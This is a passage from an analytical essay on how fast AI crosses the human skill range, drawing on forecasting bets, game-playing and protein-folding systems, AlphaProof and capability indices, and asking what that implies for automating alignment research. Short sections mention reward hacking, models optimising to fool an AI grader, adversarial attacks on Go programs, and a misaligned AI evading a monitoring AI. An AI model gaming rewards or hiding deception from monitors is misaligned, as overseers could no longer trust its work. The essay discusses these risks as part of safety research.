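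This surprise has at least two possible explanations. AI may have crossed the human range unusually fast in competition mathematics while progressing as expected in other skills. The earlier exit date for mathematics could then shorten, but not lengthen, the period in which AI is at human level in every skill. Or AI may have progressed faster than Christiano expected in every skill, making all the entry and exit dates earlier. If they all moved by the same amount, the period would start earlier but last just as long. Christiano's loss of the bet is consistent with both explanations. When the market resolved, one commenter wrote that they had lost track of which models of the world had produced the disagreement.

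### Predictions about AI research

Some of the less formal predictions in the chats bear more directly on whether AI can help with alignment research. In September 2021, shortly after OpenAI released Codex, a model that writes code, Christiano expected a series of crappy and then slightly less crappy coding assistants, which would speed up programming a great deal before superintelligence. That has happened, but he also guessed that income from Codex would start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Even starting from $10 million in 2022, that gives only $80 million in 2025. Anthropic said in December 2025 that its assistant Claude Code alone was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. Yudkowsky had said he would not be very surprised by five years of stagnation or by a massive leap within two, but he deserves little credit for the outcome falling within such a wide range.

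They also disagreed about what GPT-3 lacked. Christiano thought its poor grasp of what was going on would fade with larger models and perhaps a different training objective. Yudkowsky thought fixing it would take a major change in architecture. GPT-4 was still a transformer, the same basic design as GPT-3, and much of the later improvement came from new ways of training. This favours Christiano, although companies now keep most details of their models secret, and the two men could not agree on how large a change had to be to count as major.

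Another of Christiano's predictions may be failing. He did not expect automated researchers to be able to do the machine-learning experiments of 2020 without human input until the world economy had doubled over a four-year period. In Anthropic's 2026 experiments, Claude came close to this when it worked by itself to try dozens of ways to correct a stronger model, though people chose the problem and the tests. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and the world economy is growing at around 3 percent. Christiano allowed that such researchers might appear at the start of the doubling, so he could still be right if growth rises very soon.

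If it doesn't, he will have been wrong about the order in which AI transforms research and the rest of the economy. That would fit Yudkowsky's expectation that the economy will make little use of AI until late. But it would not weaken the case for bootstrapping, which depends on AI being useful in laboratories rather than factories.

The doubling of research speed that Christiano described may also be near, at least inside one company. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, close to his factor of two, with people still directing the work. Yudkowsky's phrase "half-genius systems" would fairly describe the models doing that work. In Christiano's example, the next doubling took six months.

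## How long AI took to cross the human range in measured tasks

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued mostly about a few striking cases, which can't show how long AI usually takes to cross the human range. AI Impacts studied six tasks and published most of its results in October 2020. The table gives the dates AI Impacts chose.

| Task | Bottom of the range | Top of the range | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
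| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Highest human rating, 2006 | 49 years |
| English draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | World champion, 1994 | 38 years |
| Go | Beginner, 1987 or earlier | Top-ranked player, 2017 | At least 30 years |
| StarCraft (a video game) | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | 20 years |
| Diabetic retinopathy (diagnosing an eye disease from images) | Just below specialist, 1996 | Specialist, 2016 | 20 years |
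| ImageNet (saying what a picture shows) | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 years |

Five of the six crossings took at least 20 years, but that did not guarantee a period when AI was at human level in every task at once. AI caught up with the world draughts champion in 1994 but did not match an untrained person on ImageNet until 2012, so it would never have been at human level in a job that needed both skills. In a job that needed only chess, draughts and Go, AI would have been at human level for at least seven years, from 1987 to 1994.

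### Chess and draughts

A beginner at chess has an Elo rating of about 800, an average player 1,500 and a professional 2,200. The human record is 2,882. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) dates the start of the crossing to 1957, when the first complete chess program apparently played at about 800. That rating comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it. Another unsourced graph shows a machine rated above 1,000 by around 1950.

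The crossing ends in 2006, when the chess program Rybka reached a rating of 2,902. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match does not prove it was the stronger player overall. If the crossing were counted as ending in 1997, it would still have taken 40 years.

Chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year while crossing the human range. Over the next 14 years they gained about 47 a year, reaching a rating of 3,558. This supports MIRI's view that nothing special stops AI at human level, but it also shows that AI can pass that level slowly.

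The dates for draughts are less reliable because AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* relies mostly on Wikipedia, whose accounts sometimes conflicted. Arthur Samuel of IBM showed his program on television in 1956. AI Impacts had little direct evidence of how well it played, and took a reported 15-point rise in IBM's share price as a weak sign that it was at least as good as a beginner. By 1962 the program had beaten a man who later became champion of Connecticut. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of pancreatic cancer. Chinook took the title, but the draws suggest it was about as good as Tinsley rather than better.

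### StarCraft, eye disease and pictures

For StarCraft, both ends of the range are uncertain. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, estimated that AI reached beginner level when the game was released in 1998, after private conversations with people who write programs to play it. The crossing ends in December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional 5–0 at StarCraft II, a later game than the one used for the 1998 date.

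Many observers complained that AlphaStar had won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any person. Korzekwa (2019) mostly agreed in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. In 2019 AlphaStar played on the public European servers and finished in the top 0.15 percent of 90,000 players, or roughly the top 135, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. AI had therefore not clearly passed the best humans, and crossing the full human range probably took more than 20 years.

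AI had no beginner stage in detecting diabetic retinopathy. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* estimates that the crossing took about ten years, although the dates it gives are 20 years apart. Eye specialists correctly identified 82 percent of diseased cases and 95 percent of healthy ones. The first program, in 1996, scored 88 and 84 percent, so it was better than the specialists at finding disease but worse at recognising healthy eyes. Google's 2016 program scored 97.5 and 93.4 percent. AI therefore took 20 years to get from slightly below expert level to roughly equal.

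The programs that clinics can buy to detect diabetic retinopathy may not have reached human level even by 2016. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a test of seven algorithms on more than 300,000 images from American veterans. The algorithms found between 51 and 86 percent of cases, and most did no better than human graders.

ImageNet, which gives a program five guesses at what a picture shows, is the only task in the table where AI crossed the human range quickly. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) reports that five people who tried the task scored between 74 and 89 percent, with a median of 81. A neural network called AlexNet scored about 85 percent in 2012. The better of two trained people scored about 95 percent, and a Microsoft network passed that in 2015.

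Three years may be an underestimate, because hardly anyone practises this task. A talented person who trained at it as long as a chess master trains at chess might score much higher than 95 percent. The independent project *AI Performance on Human Tasks* used different milestones, twice the human error rate and half of it, and got four years. It also noted that about 6 percent of the dataset's labels are wrong. Beyond some point, a higher score may only mean that a program's answers more closely match those of the people who labelled the pictures.

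### Go from the first professional opponent

MIRI describes progress in Go very differently from AI Impacts. In *The Problem*, MIRI says AI took a year to go from never having won a match against the worst professionals to never losing one against the best. The main results were:

- In October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a low-ranked professional and the European champion, 5–0.
- In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol 4–1.
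- Around New Year 2017, a newer version won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals.
- In May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0.

MIRI is right about matches played on equal terms. No program had won one against a professional before October 2015, and AlphaGo never lost one afterwards. But AlphaGo did lose the fourth game of its match against Lee Sedol, and Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, acknowledged that the way it lost at least partly invalidated what he had written about its play during the match. AlphaGo took about 14 months to go from its first win over a professional to its run of 60 games without a loss.

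Strong Go programs can still lose in unusual situations. David Wu, who developed one called KataGo, told Scientific American that they are "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases.

The larger problem is that MIRI's sentence makes the Go programs of early 2015 sound hopeless against professionals, although programs had been catching up for years. Handicap games, in which the weaker side starts with extra stones, show this progress. In 1997, the best program needed 11 stones to beat an 11-year-old, as Alexander recalls in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. MoGo beat a professional with nine stones in 2008, and Zen beat one with four in 2012. AlphaGo closed the rest of the gap quickly, needing no extra stones in 2015.

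Other Go programs were improving too. According to Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, a version of Zen briefly reached the 7-dan range on an online server in January 2016, reportedly because its developers had added neural networks. A Facebook program had reached 5-dan, two or three ranks higher than a few months earlier.

In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) of AI Impacts starts the range at beginner level. Early programs rarely played in human tournaments and so had no ratings, and only informed guesses suggest that they were better than beginners by 1987. Grace chose 2017 as the end because AlphaGo defeated Ke Jie that year and a newer version later won 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten him. If the older version could win more than 11 percent of its games against Ke, the newer one should win more than half.

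The crossing time for Go therefore depends on the start and end points chosen. AI beat Ke at least 30 years after it reached beginner level, nine years after its win with a nine-stone handicap, and 19 months after its first win over a professional without a handicap. It beat Lee five months after that first no-handicap win.

### Ten years or a few

In the AI Impacts data, only ImageNet took less than ten years when counted from beginner level. The data therefore do not support even Greenblatt's weaker version of the claim in MIRI's essay, "typically within 10 years, often within just a few years". The essay's defender chose later starting points for some tasks. He counted Go from 2009, when programs were using a better search method, and got about eight years. He counted recognising dogs from AlexNet and got about five. He still got about 40 years for chess, which he called a weird outlier.

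Greenblatt's version holds up better if the count starts at professional level. It then fits Go and also the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, on which AI took two or three years to go from the level of weaker champions to beating the best, according to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*. Chess is a partial exception, because a machine called Belle reached professional level in 1983, 14 years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov and 23 before Rybka's record. Limit Texas hold 'em, a form of poker, is harder to judge. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* found that AI took 18 years to go from better than average to unbeatable, but developers tested their programs almost entirely against professionals, so nobody knows exactly when the programs passed ordinary players.

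For replacing researchers, the human range is better measured from professional level than from beginner level. A beginner at research is something like a first-year student, and a thousand first-year students working alone would probably not solve alignment. So the decades AI took to go from beginner to weak professional at chess are no evidence that it will spend decades as a useful substitute for a scientist.

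But bootstrapping can begin before AI replaces anyone. A mediocre programmer can save a scientist a lot of work, whereas an amateur can't help a Go champion much during a game. AI becomes useful once its work is worth more than the time people spend explaining the task and checking the result. On many research tasks, it will reach that point before it matches the weakest professional.

Professional researchers also vary widely in productivity. AI Impacts cites a 1957 finding by the physicist William Shockley that the most productive scientists in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. This suggests there may be quite a lot of room between a weak researcher and a great one, although productivity depends on more than ability. If an AI started at the bottom of a tenfold range and doubled its output every year, it would take a little over three years to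 reach the top. The doubling time is only an illustration, and a company could also increase output by running more copies of the AI.

### Grace and Alexander on the width of the human range

Before AlphaGo's first match, Grace had cited chess and Go as evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that the village idiot and Einstein are relatively close in intelligence. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, added that AI took about two decades to cross the human range in backgammon, and that machine translation and driving also seemed to be improving gradually. The clearest cases of faster progress were easy or narrow tasks such as arithmetic. She concluded that general AI would take some time to get from doing minimum-wage work to doing AI research.

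She also thought that combining many skills would not make progress much faster, even if AI crossed the human range in each at a different time. She is right about average performance. In the invented job with skills A, B and C, AI takes four years to cross the human range in each skill, but its average performance rises for nine years, from when it enters the range in the first skill until it leaves the range in the last. AI could therefore become more useful over a long time without ever being at human level in all three skills at once.

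Grace gave two reasons why general AI might differ from board games. Faster hardware may have driven most of the progress in board games, while general AI might depend more on new algorithms or more training data. Human brains might also benefit much more from extra size than chess programs do from extra hardware.

Her rough calculation for the second reason starts with brain size, which has a standard deviation of about 10 percent, so doubling it is an increase of about seven standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. The correlation between brain size and intelligence is about a third, so that increase corresponds to about two standard deviations of intelligence. If one standard deviation of chess skill is about 300 Elo points, and half of the variation comes from intelligence, a person with a brain twice as large would play about 300 points better. Chess programs gain only 30 to 60 points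 each time their hardware doubles.

At 300 points per doubling, AI would need about seven doublings to get from a beginner's 800 points to the human record. At 30 to 60 points per doubling, it would need 35 to 70, unless its software improved as well. The higher rate could shorten the crossing from decades to years. But a correlation among people does not show that doubling a brain would improve it this much, and nobody's brain is close to seven standard deviations larger than average. Grace called the correlations problematic and left the question open.

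Alexander originally thought the evidence favoured Yudkowsky. He had written that Go programs went from never having beaten a professional to beating a world champion in six months. Grace's data persuaded him that Go's rapid progress was unusual, and in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* he tried to reconcile her data with Yudkowsky's argument. He thought her point about harmful mutations explained the differences among people, but not why those differences should look large compared with the difference between a person and a mouse.

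Alexander then suggested that chess may use the brain very inefficiently. He imagined a girl whose parents have locked her computer so that it runs only *Minecraft*. She can build a calculator out of blocks, but it will be extremely slow, however fast the computer is. Bad chess players may be using their brains in a similar way, while good players have found a way to use more of the brain's real power. The human range would then be wide in chess and narrow in tasks that brains evolved to do. Alexander himself raised driving as an objection. It depends on vision and movement, so its range should be narrow, but self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

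He ended up leaning towards a wide human range, though he found it shocking. In one sample of 46 men, brain volume varied from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. Chimpanzee brains measure 275 to 500, so the gap between the largest and smallest human brains was nearly as big as the gap between the smallest human brain and a chimpanzee's. He acknowledged that brain volume is a very weak measure of intelligence.

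Practice may explain part of the conflict more simply. A chess beginner and a champion differ mainly in how much chess they have played, and the beginner may be just as intelligent. Yudkowsky's argument is about differences between brains, so AI's slow crossing from beginner to champion doesn't refute it. AI Impacts likewise suggests that general intelligence may behave differently from the measured skills because training affects it less. But research depends on both general intelligence and training. An AI that was excellent at learning in general would still need to learn what a scientist learns over ten or twenty years, and the AI Impacts data can't show how quickly it would do so.

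### Few tasks and uneven investment

The sample has only six tasks, four of which are games. AI Impacts could study only tasks for which someone had compared AI with people over a long period. A commenter on Alexander's essay pointed out that people hold contests against computers only where both sides have a chance, which rules out tasks such as compiling spreadsheets. Tasks on which AI overtook people almost at once are therefore likely to be missing, which makes crossings look slower than they usually are.

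The slowest crossings are missing too, because a crossing's length can be measured only once it has ended. This biases the sample in the other direction. Robots have been handling objects since the 1970s, but *AI Performance on Human Tasks* gives no start date for the crossing in dexterity because robots' dexterity was still too far below a person's.

Crossing times also depend on how much people spend. To beat Kasparov in 1997, Deep Blue needed special chips that evaluated up to 200 million positions a second. In 2006, a program that evaluated about 8 million a second beat Vladimir Kramnik, the next generation's champion. Without IBM's spending on Deep Blue, AI would probably have taken several more years to beat a champion. In Go, no one invested heavily until DeepMind, and by then programs already played at the level of strong amateurs.

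Companies now invest far more in AI, so progress across the human range that took hobbyists and small teams 30 years might take much less time today. But research automation is already getting heavy investment while AI still needs people to direct it, so a late jump like the one in Go is less likely.

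## Self-play games and protein folding as guides to research ability

MIRI's two main examples of AI quickly overtaking people are Go and protein structure prediction. DeepMind built the decisive program for each, but the two programs learned differently. Either example is a good guide to how well AI could do research only if research belongs to the same reference class, meaning the set of past cases used to predict a new one.

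### How AlphaGo Zero learned

Earlier versions of AlphaGo began by imitating human experts, but AlphaGo Zero learned only by self-play, or playing against copies of itself. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained in *AlphaGo Zero* that human knowledge is sometimes too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable, so DeepMind wanted a method that didn't need it.

The training loop, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues set out in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, works as follows:

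1. A neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.
2. A tree search looks ahead from that position 1,600 times. Each time, it follows moves that have looked good so far or that it has hardly tried, until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates.
3. The program picks its move according to how often the search tried each one. It plays both sides this way until the game ends and the rules decide the winner.
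4. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities get closer to the search's choices and its estimates get closer to the actual results.
5. The new network plays 400 games against the best earlier one. If it wins more than 55 percent of them, it takes over generating games.

In step 2, the search always follows the move with the highest value of

Q + *k*P√(ΣN) / (1 + N).

Q is the average evaluation of the positions the move has led to, P is the probability the network gave it, N is how often the search has tried it, ΣN is the total for all the moves, and *k* is a constant. The second term shrinks as the search tries a move more often, so the search relies on the network's suggestions at first and on its own findings later. Step 4 minimises

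(z − v)² − Σ π log p + *c*‖θ‖².

Here z is the result (1 for a win and −1 for a loss), v is the network's estimate of it, π is the share of the search's attempts that went to each move, and p is the network's probability for that move. The last term keeps the network's parameters, θ, small so that it doesn't memorise its games.

The loop works because the search plays much better than the network alone, so the network always has a stronger player to copy. Copying it makes the next search stronger. The fully trained network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without the search and 5,185 with it.

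AlphaGo Zero's first training run took three days and 4.9 million games. After three hours, it was greedily capturing stones like a human beginner. After 36 hours, it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, which DeepMind had trained for several months. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100–0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games to produce its strongest player. Even within Go, the program did not learn skills in the order people do. Ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things people learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

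This one program therefore crossed most of the human range in about 33 hours, although Go programs as a whole had taken decades. The 33 hours exclude the time people spent inventing the method, but they show how fast a training run can pass through human level once the method is known.

Developers can still get a human-level system from a fast training run. DeepMind's run produced a new copy of the network every 1,000 steps, or about every six minutes, so the company could have kept a player of almost any strength. Developers of an AI researcher could do the same if they could tell how capable each copy was and were willing to use a weaker one while their competitors went ahead.

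AlphaGo Zero also depended on features of Go that few other tasks share. It had perfect knowledge of the rules, so it could simulate any sequence of moves exactly. Every game had a definite result, because DeepMind trained it with a scoring system that, unlike the usual human ones, is well defined even when a game stops early. Trials were also quick, with the program finishing about 19 games a second. Silver and colleagues wrote that their approach applies most directly to games in which both players can see everything and one player's gain is the other's loss.

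### AlphaFold 2 and its library of answers

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Predicting that shape from the amino acid sequence was an open problem for more than 50 years. Every two years, a competition called CASP gives research groups the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have recently found but not published, and compares the groups' predictions with the experimental results.

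DeepMind first entered CASP, a protein structure prediction contest, in 2018. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) reports that its first AlphaFold had the best prediction for 25 of 43 test proteins, compared with 3 for the next best method. But its median error was 6.6 ångströms, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaFold 2's median backbone error in 2020 was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best group.

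The errors from 2018 and 2020 may not be directly comparable, because the mix of easy and hard proteins can differ. CASP also scores each prediction out of 100, and a score of about 90 is comparable to an experimental result. In the hardest category, AlphaFold's median score rose from 59 in 2018 to 87 in 2020. The next best predictions in 2020 were 25 points lower, only slightly better than AlphaFold's in 2018.

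This was a real jump, and it came from a redesign. DeepMind spent about six months trying to improve the first AlphaFold, decided that it would never be accurate enough, and started again. For the next six months to a year, the new system was worse than the old one. Rothman also reports that a rival group led by David Baker built a program approaching AlphaFold 2's accuracy after hearing DeepMind describe its main ideas. The group published within days of DeepMind's paper, in the summer of 2021. AlphaFold 2 supports Yudkowsky's view that a change in design can bring a sudden advance, but it gives less support to the idea that one developer will keep a long lead.

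DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 by supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, rather than by self-play. The answers came from a public archive that experimenters had built up over decades, with structures for about 100,000 different proteins. The network also compared each protein's sequence with those of its evolutionary relatives, because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together.

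Jumper and colleagues found that this was enough for high accuracy, but they improved accuracy further by having the trained network predict about 350,000 more structures. They kept the highest-confidence predictions and trained a new network on a mixture of these and the experimental structures. This resembles self-play in that the program made some of its own training data. But unlike a game-playing program, it had no rules for checking which predictions were right, and it still depended on the archive.

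Determining a single protein structure can take months or years of experimental work. If each took one person only six months, the archive of known structures would represent 50,000 years of work. Alignment research has no comparable collection of solved problems.

### What human level means for protein structures

Unaided people have no real range of skill at predicting protein structure for AI to cross, because nobody can look at a long sequence of amino acids and write down the protein's shape. CASP has "human" groups, but *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* explains that these are teams whose members may intervene in the predictions. They get two weeks for most proteins and can study the results of fully automated groups, which get 72 hours.

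People find structures by experiment instead. They have to produce enough of the protein, purify it, prepare a suitable sample and collect good data, and the work can fail at any stage. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* reports that when DeepMind applied AlphaFold to human proteins, only 35 percent of them had an entry in the archive, and many entries covered only part of the protein.

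AlphaFold 2 is far faster than experimenters but not clearly more accurate. Rothman says its predictions were about as good as the best experiments for almost two-thirds of the proteins in the 2020 competition. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* reports a small improvement by 2022 and almost none by 2024, probably because the best predictions already agree with experiments as closely as experimental error allows. Since people grade predictions against experimental measurements, they can hardly show that a program is more accurate than those measurements.

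MIRI's statement that AI vastly surpassed human abilities in this field is therefore true of speed but not of accuracy, where the best AI stayed roughly level with experimenters for at least four years. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, conclude that the predictions speed up experiments without replacing them. AI took over one step of this research and made the people who do the rest more productive, which is how Leike hopes the automation of alignment research will begin.

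Protein researchers can also check a disputed result against a measured structure. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* reports that when AlphaFold 2's predictions came in, an assessor said the group was either close to solving the problem or had somehow cheated. Another group then entered a particularly difficult membrane protein as a test. AlphaFold 2 scored about 80 on it, and the next best groups scored about 55. An alignment researcher who suspects that an AI's proposal is wrong has no comparable measurement to check it against.

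### Bringing part of the game to mathematics

The obvious objection to using Go as a guide to research is that research has no simulator, feedback is slow, and experts often disagree about what counts as success. No program can predict exactly how a model will behave before anyone trains it. A laboratory running a thousand day-long experiments at a time would need more than 13 years to match the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in three days. And when experts disagree about which alignment work is promising, training has no agreed result to reward.

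Part of the answer is to train AI on research tasks with results that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests or a proof is correct. A training signal computed this way is called a verifiable reward. DeepMind used this approach for AlphaProof, which solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a computer language whose checker confirms every logical step.

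Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) adapt the Go setting to formal proofs in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. The current state of the proof replaces the board, and a command that advances the proof replaces a move. A network generates commands and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be, and a tree search tries the commands out. Lean checks whether the result is valid. The system loses one point for each command, so training favours short proofs.

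Unlike Go, mathematics has no single starting position from which a program can reach every problem. DeepMind therefore used a language model to translate about a million ordinary problems into around 80 million formal ones. Many translations were unfaithful, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove them. Lean checked its proofs and disproofs, and the network trained on the results. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated easier or more general versions of each problem and trained on those for days.

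AlphaProof still needed more human help than AlphaGo Zero. Before the main loop, DeepMind trained it on about 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) of code and mathematics, and then on 300,000 steps from human-written proofs. Experts translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and another language model generated candidate answers for problems that required one.

AlphaProof's performance also varied across areas of mathematics, even though it had an exact checker. It solved 76 percent of past Olympiad problems in number theory and 73 percent in algebra, but only 20 percent in combinatorics. Lean checks combinatorics proofs as strictly as any others, so something else must have limited AlphaProof. More computing power improved its results only slowly. A 360,000-fold increase, from two minutes on one of Google's AI chips to 500 chip-days per problem, raised its overall success rate from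 33 to 58 percent, or about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling.

### Reasoning models and tasks that no program can check

Reasoning models are general language models trained in a similar way. The model writes several long attempts at a problem in ordinary language. A program compares the final answers with a known answer, or runs the model's code against tests. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples, and the leading models of 2025 and 2026 build on this approach.

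Hubert and colleagues say that these early models improved with the logarithm of the computing power used, both in training and in answering, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the computing power again. Progress can still be quick when companies multiply their spending and improve their methods. The paper describes the Olympiad as still out of reach for language models, but they had reached the gold-medal standard four months before it appeared.

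These rewards are easier to cheat than Lean's. A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and code can pass its tests without doing what the user wanted. The cheating on METR's long tasks shows how much this can matter. Even with Lean, DeepMind had to reject steps that used a placeholder meant for unfinished proofs.

Training on tasks that a program can check may also improve a model's work on tasks that a program can't. The language models that won Olympiad gold in 2025 may be an example, since people had to grade their proofs. Either skills learned on checkable problems carried over to these proofs, or the companies that built the models found another way to grade proofs in training. The companies have published too little to show which.

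METR found that models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding, which is less encouraging. This suggests that any transfer from training in mathematics and code is too weak to make models as good at judgement as they are at coding. Some ability may still transfer, since the models might have been even worse at judgement without that training. Showing how much transfers would require comparing models that differ only in whether they had this training.

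Developers can also use another AI model to grade work that no program can check. This provides a training signal for almost any task, but the model being trained learns to produce whatever the grader approves of. If the grader mistakes a persuasive alignment argument for a correct one, more training will make the arguments more persuasive. OpenAI hoped to solve this problem by using AI to help people supervise AI.

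### Superhuman programs that people can beat

Go programs can have serious weaknesses even after training on millions of games in an exact simulator. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a program trained to find weaknesses in KataGo. The program found an attack simple enough for a person to use. The attacker builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't defend it until it is too late.

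One of the researchers, a Go expert, used this method to beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at settings where even top professionals normally can't beat them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the same person won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server.

KataGo's developer then added examples of such attacks to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers adapted their attacking program, which then beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 65 percent of games. After the developer added more examples, another adapted attacker won 56 percent of its games against the May 2024 version. KataGo was searching 65,536 positions per move in those games, about 40 times as many as AlphaGo Zero used in training, so more search did not remove the weakness. The attackers won less often than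 they had against the original version, however.

A program can be superhuman against ordinary opponents and still lose to someone who knows its weakness. The exit date for Go depends on which kind of opponent one means. Self-play probably gave KataGo little practice with these rings because strong players rarely make them. An AI that does research may have similar blind spots on problems unlike those it trained on, even if it beats every human on standard tests.

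This has mixed implications for bootstrapping. People might be able to find and exploit weaknesses in an AI that is otherwise far more capable than they are. But a dangerous AI might also find weaknesses in a superhuman AI that people had trained to monitor it. People may never find out if the monitoring AI misses a well-hidden deception, whereas anyone can see when KataGo has lost a game of Go.

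### Which alignment tasks resemble games

Go and protein folding predict AI's progress on some research tasks better than on others, depending on how people can check the results. The table starts with the alignment tasks that are easiest to check.

| Task | How people can check it | Weakness of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Proving that a small program has a stated property | A proof checker | The property may leave out something important |
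| Making the code for an experiment run faster | Timing and automatic tests | Code can pass the tests and still be wrong |
| Finding bad behaviour that researchers deliberately trained into a model | Comparison with what they put in | Behaviour that arises by itself may look different |
| Correcting a misaligned model | Scores on alignment tests | The tests only approximate real situations |
| Predicting whether a method will work on a much stronger model | Building and studying that model | The answer comes late, and failure may be dangerous |
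| Choosing a research direction, or judging an argument that superintelligence is safe | Expert opinion | Experts disagree and can be wrong together |

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaProof are most relevant to the first two tasks. AI could get far ahead of people at these soon after it becomes useful, since developers can generate new problems and check the answers with little effort. AlphaFold 2 is the closer comparison for finding planted bad behaviour. Researchers would need a large collection of models with known faults, but they can make these much faster than experimenters can determine protein structures. Claude Sonnet 5's attempts to correct a stronger model fall in the middle of the table, because it got quick feedback from the tests, but they could not prove that the model was aligned.

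Neither Go nor protein folding gives much reason to expect AI to pass human level quickly at choosing research directions or judging safety arguments. AI may well improve at these two tasks more slowly, or improve because general ability carries over from other work. The two precedents give more support to MIRI's claim that AI's skills will be uneven than to its claim that AI will pass human level quickly at every task. If AI becomes superhuman at proofs and code first, people could use it for those while they continue to do the other two tasks themselves.

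That division of work could also favour the wrong kind of progress, because training on verifiable rewards may help AI build stronger models sooner than it helps people align them. Developers can often run a benchmark to check whether a change makes a model more capable, but they have much weaker measures of whether it makes a superintelligence safe.

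## Slow and broad progress in language models

The systems that mastered Go and predicted protein structures each did one thing, but a single language model can write code, answer science questions, translate and draft essays. Since GPT-3 in 2020, each generation has usually been better than the last at most of these tasks. People who doubt that AI will quickly pass human level treat this record as their best evidence. They say AI has for years been worse than people at some things and better at others, and will probably keep improving in the same way.

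In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), Pope expected smoother, though not necessarily slower, AI progress than Yudkowsky did. GPT-4 beat most people on many difficult exams but couldn't reliably count the words in a sentence. Pope didn't expect a sudden jump from such mixed abilities to being better than people at everything. He also thought AI could transform or endanger the world while it was still worse than people at some tasks.

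Pope and MIRI therefore agree that AI has uneven skills, but disagree about whether it will suddenly become superhuman at all of them.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, can usually track progress for only a few years, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100 percent. To track progress for longer, Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, combines 41 benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), according to its *Overview*.

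According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, which is its ECI, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch estimates all three numbers together using only benchmark scores, not release dates or computing power. Models rank higher if they do well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks rank as more difficult if capable models do badly on them. Because many models have taken some of the same benchmarks, Epoch can also compare two models that have none in common.

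The unit is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The table lists some of the models that set a new record. It uses Epoch's data from 1 September 2026, which do not include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 2025 | 155.1 |
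| GPT-5.5 Pro | Apr 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Jun 2026 | 162.5 |

The record rose by 6 points a year among models without reasoning training, and has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models since they first appeared in September 2024. When reasoning models arrived, their trend line was also about 4.7 points above the older one, a jump equal to nearly nine months of progress at the old pace. Since o1, no model in the data has beaten the previous record by more than 3.2 points, which is less than three months of progress at the new pace.

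This is close to what Pope expected. The most important new training method since GPT-4 more than doubled the pace of progress, but it did not take models from mixed abilities to superhuman ones in one step. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, dated the change to April 2024 and found that the pace rose from about 8 points a year to 15, though it relied partly on very uncertain scores from before 2023.

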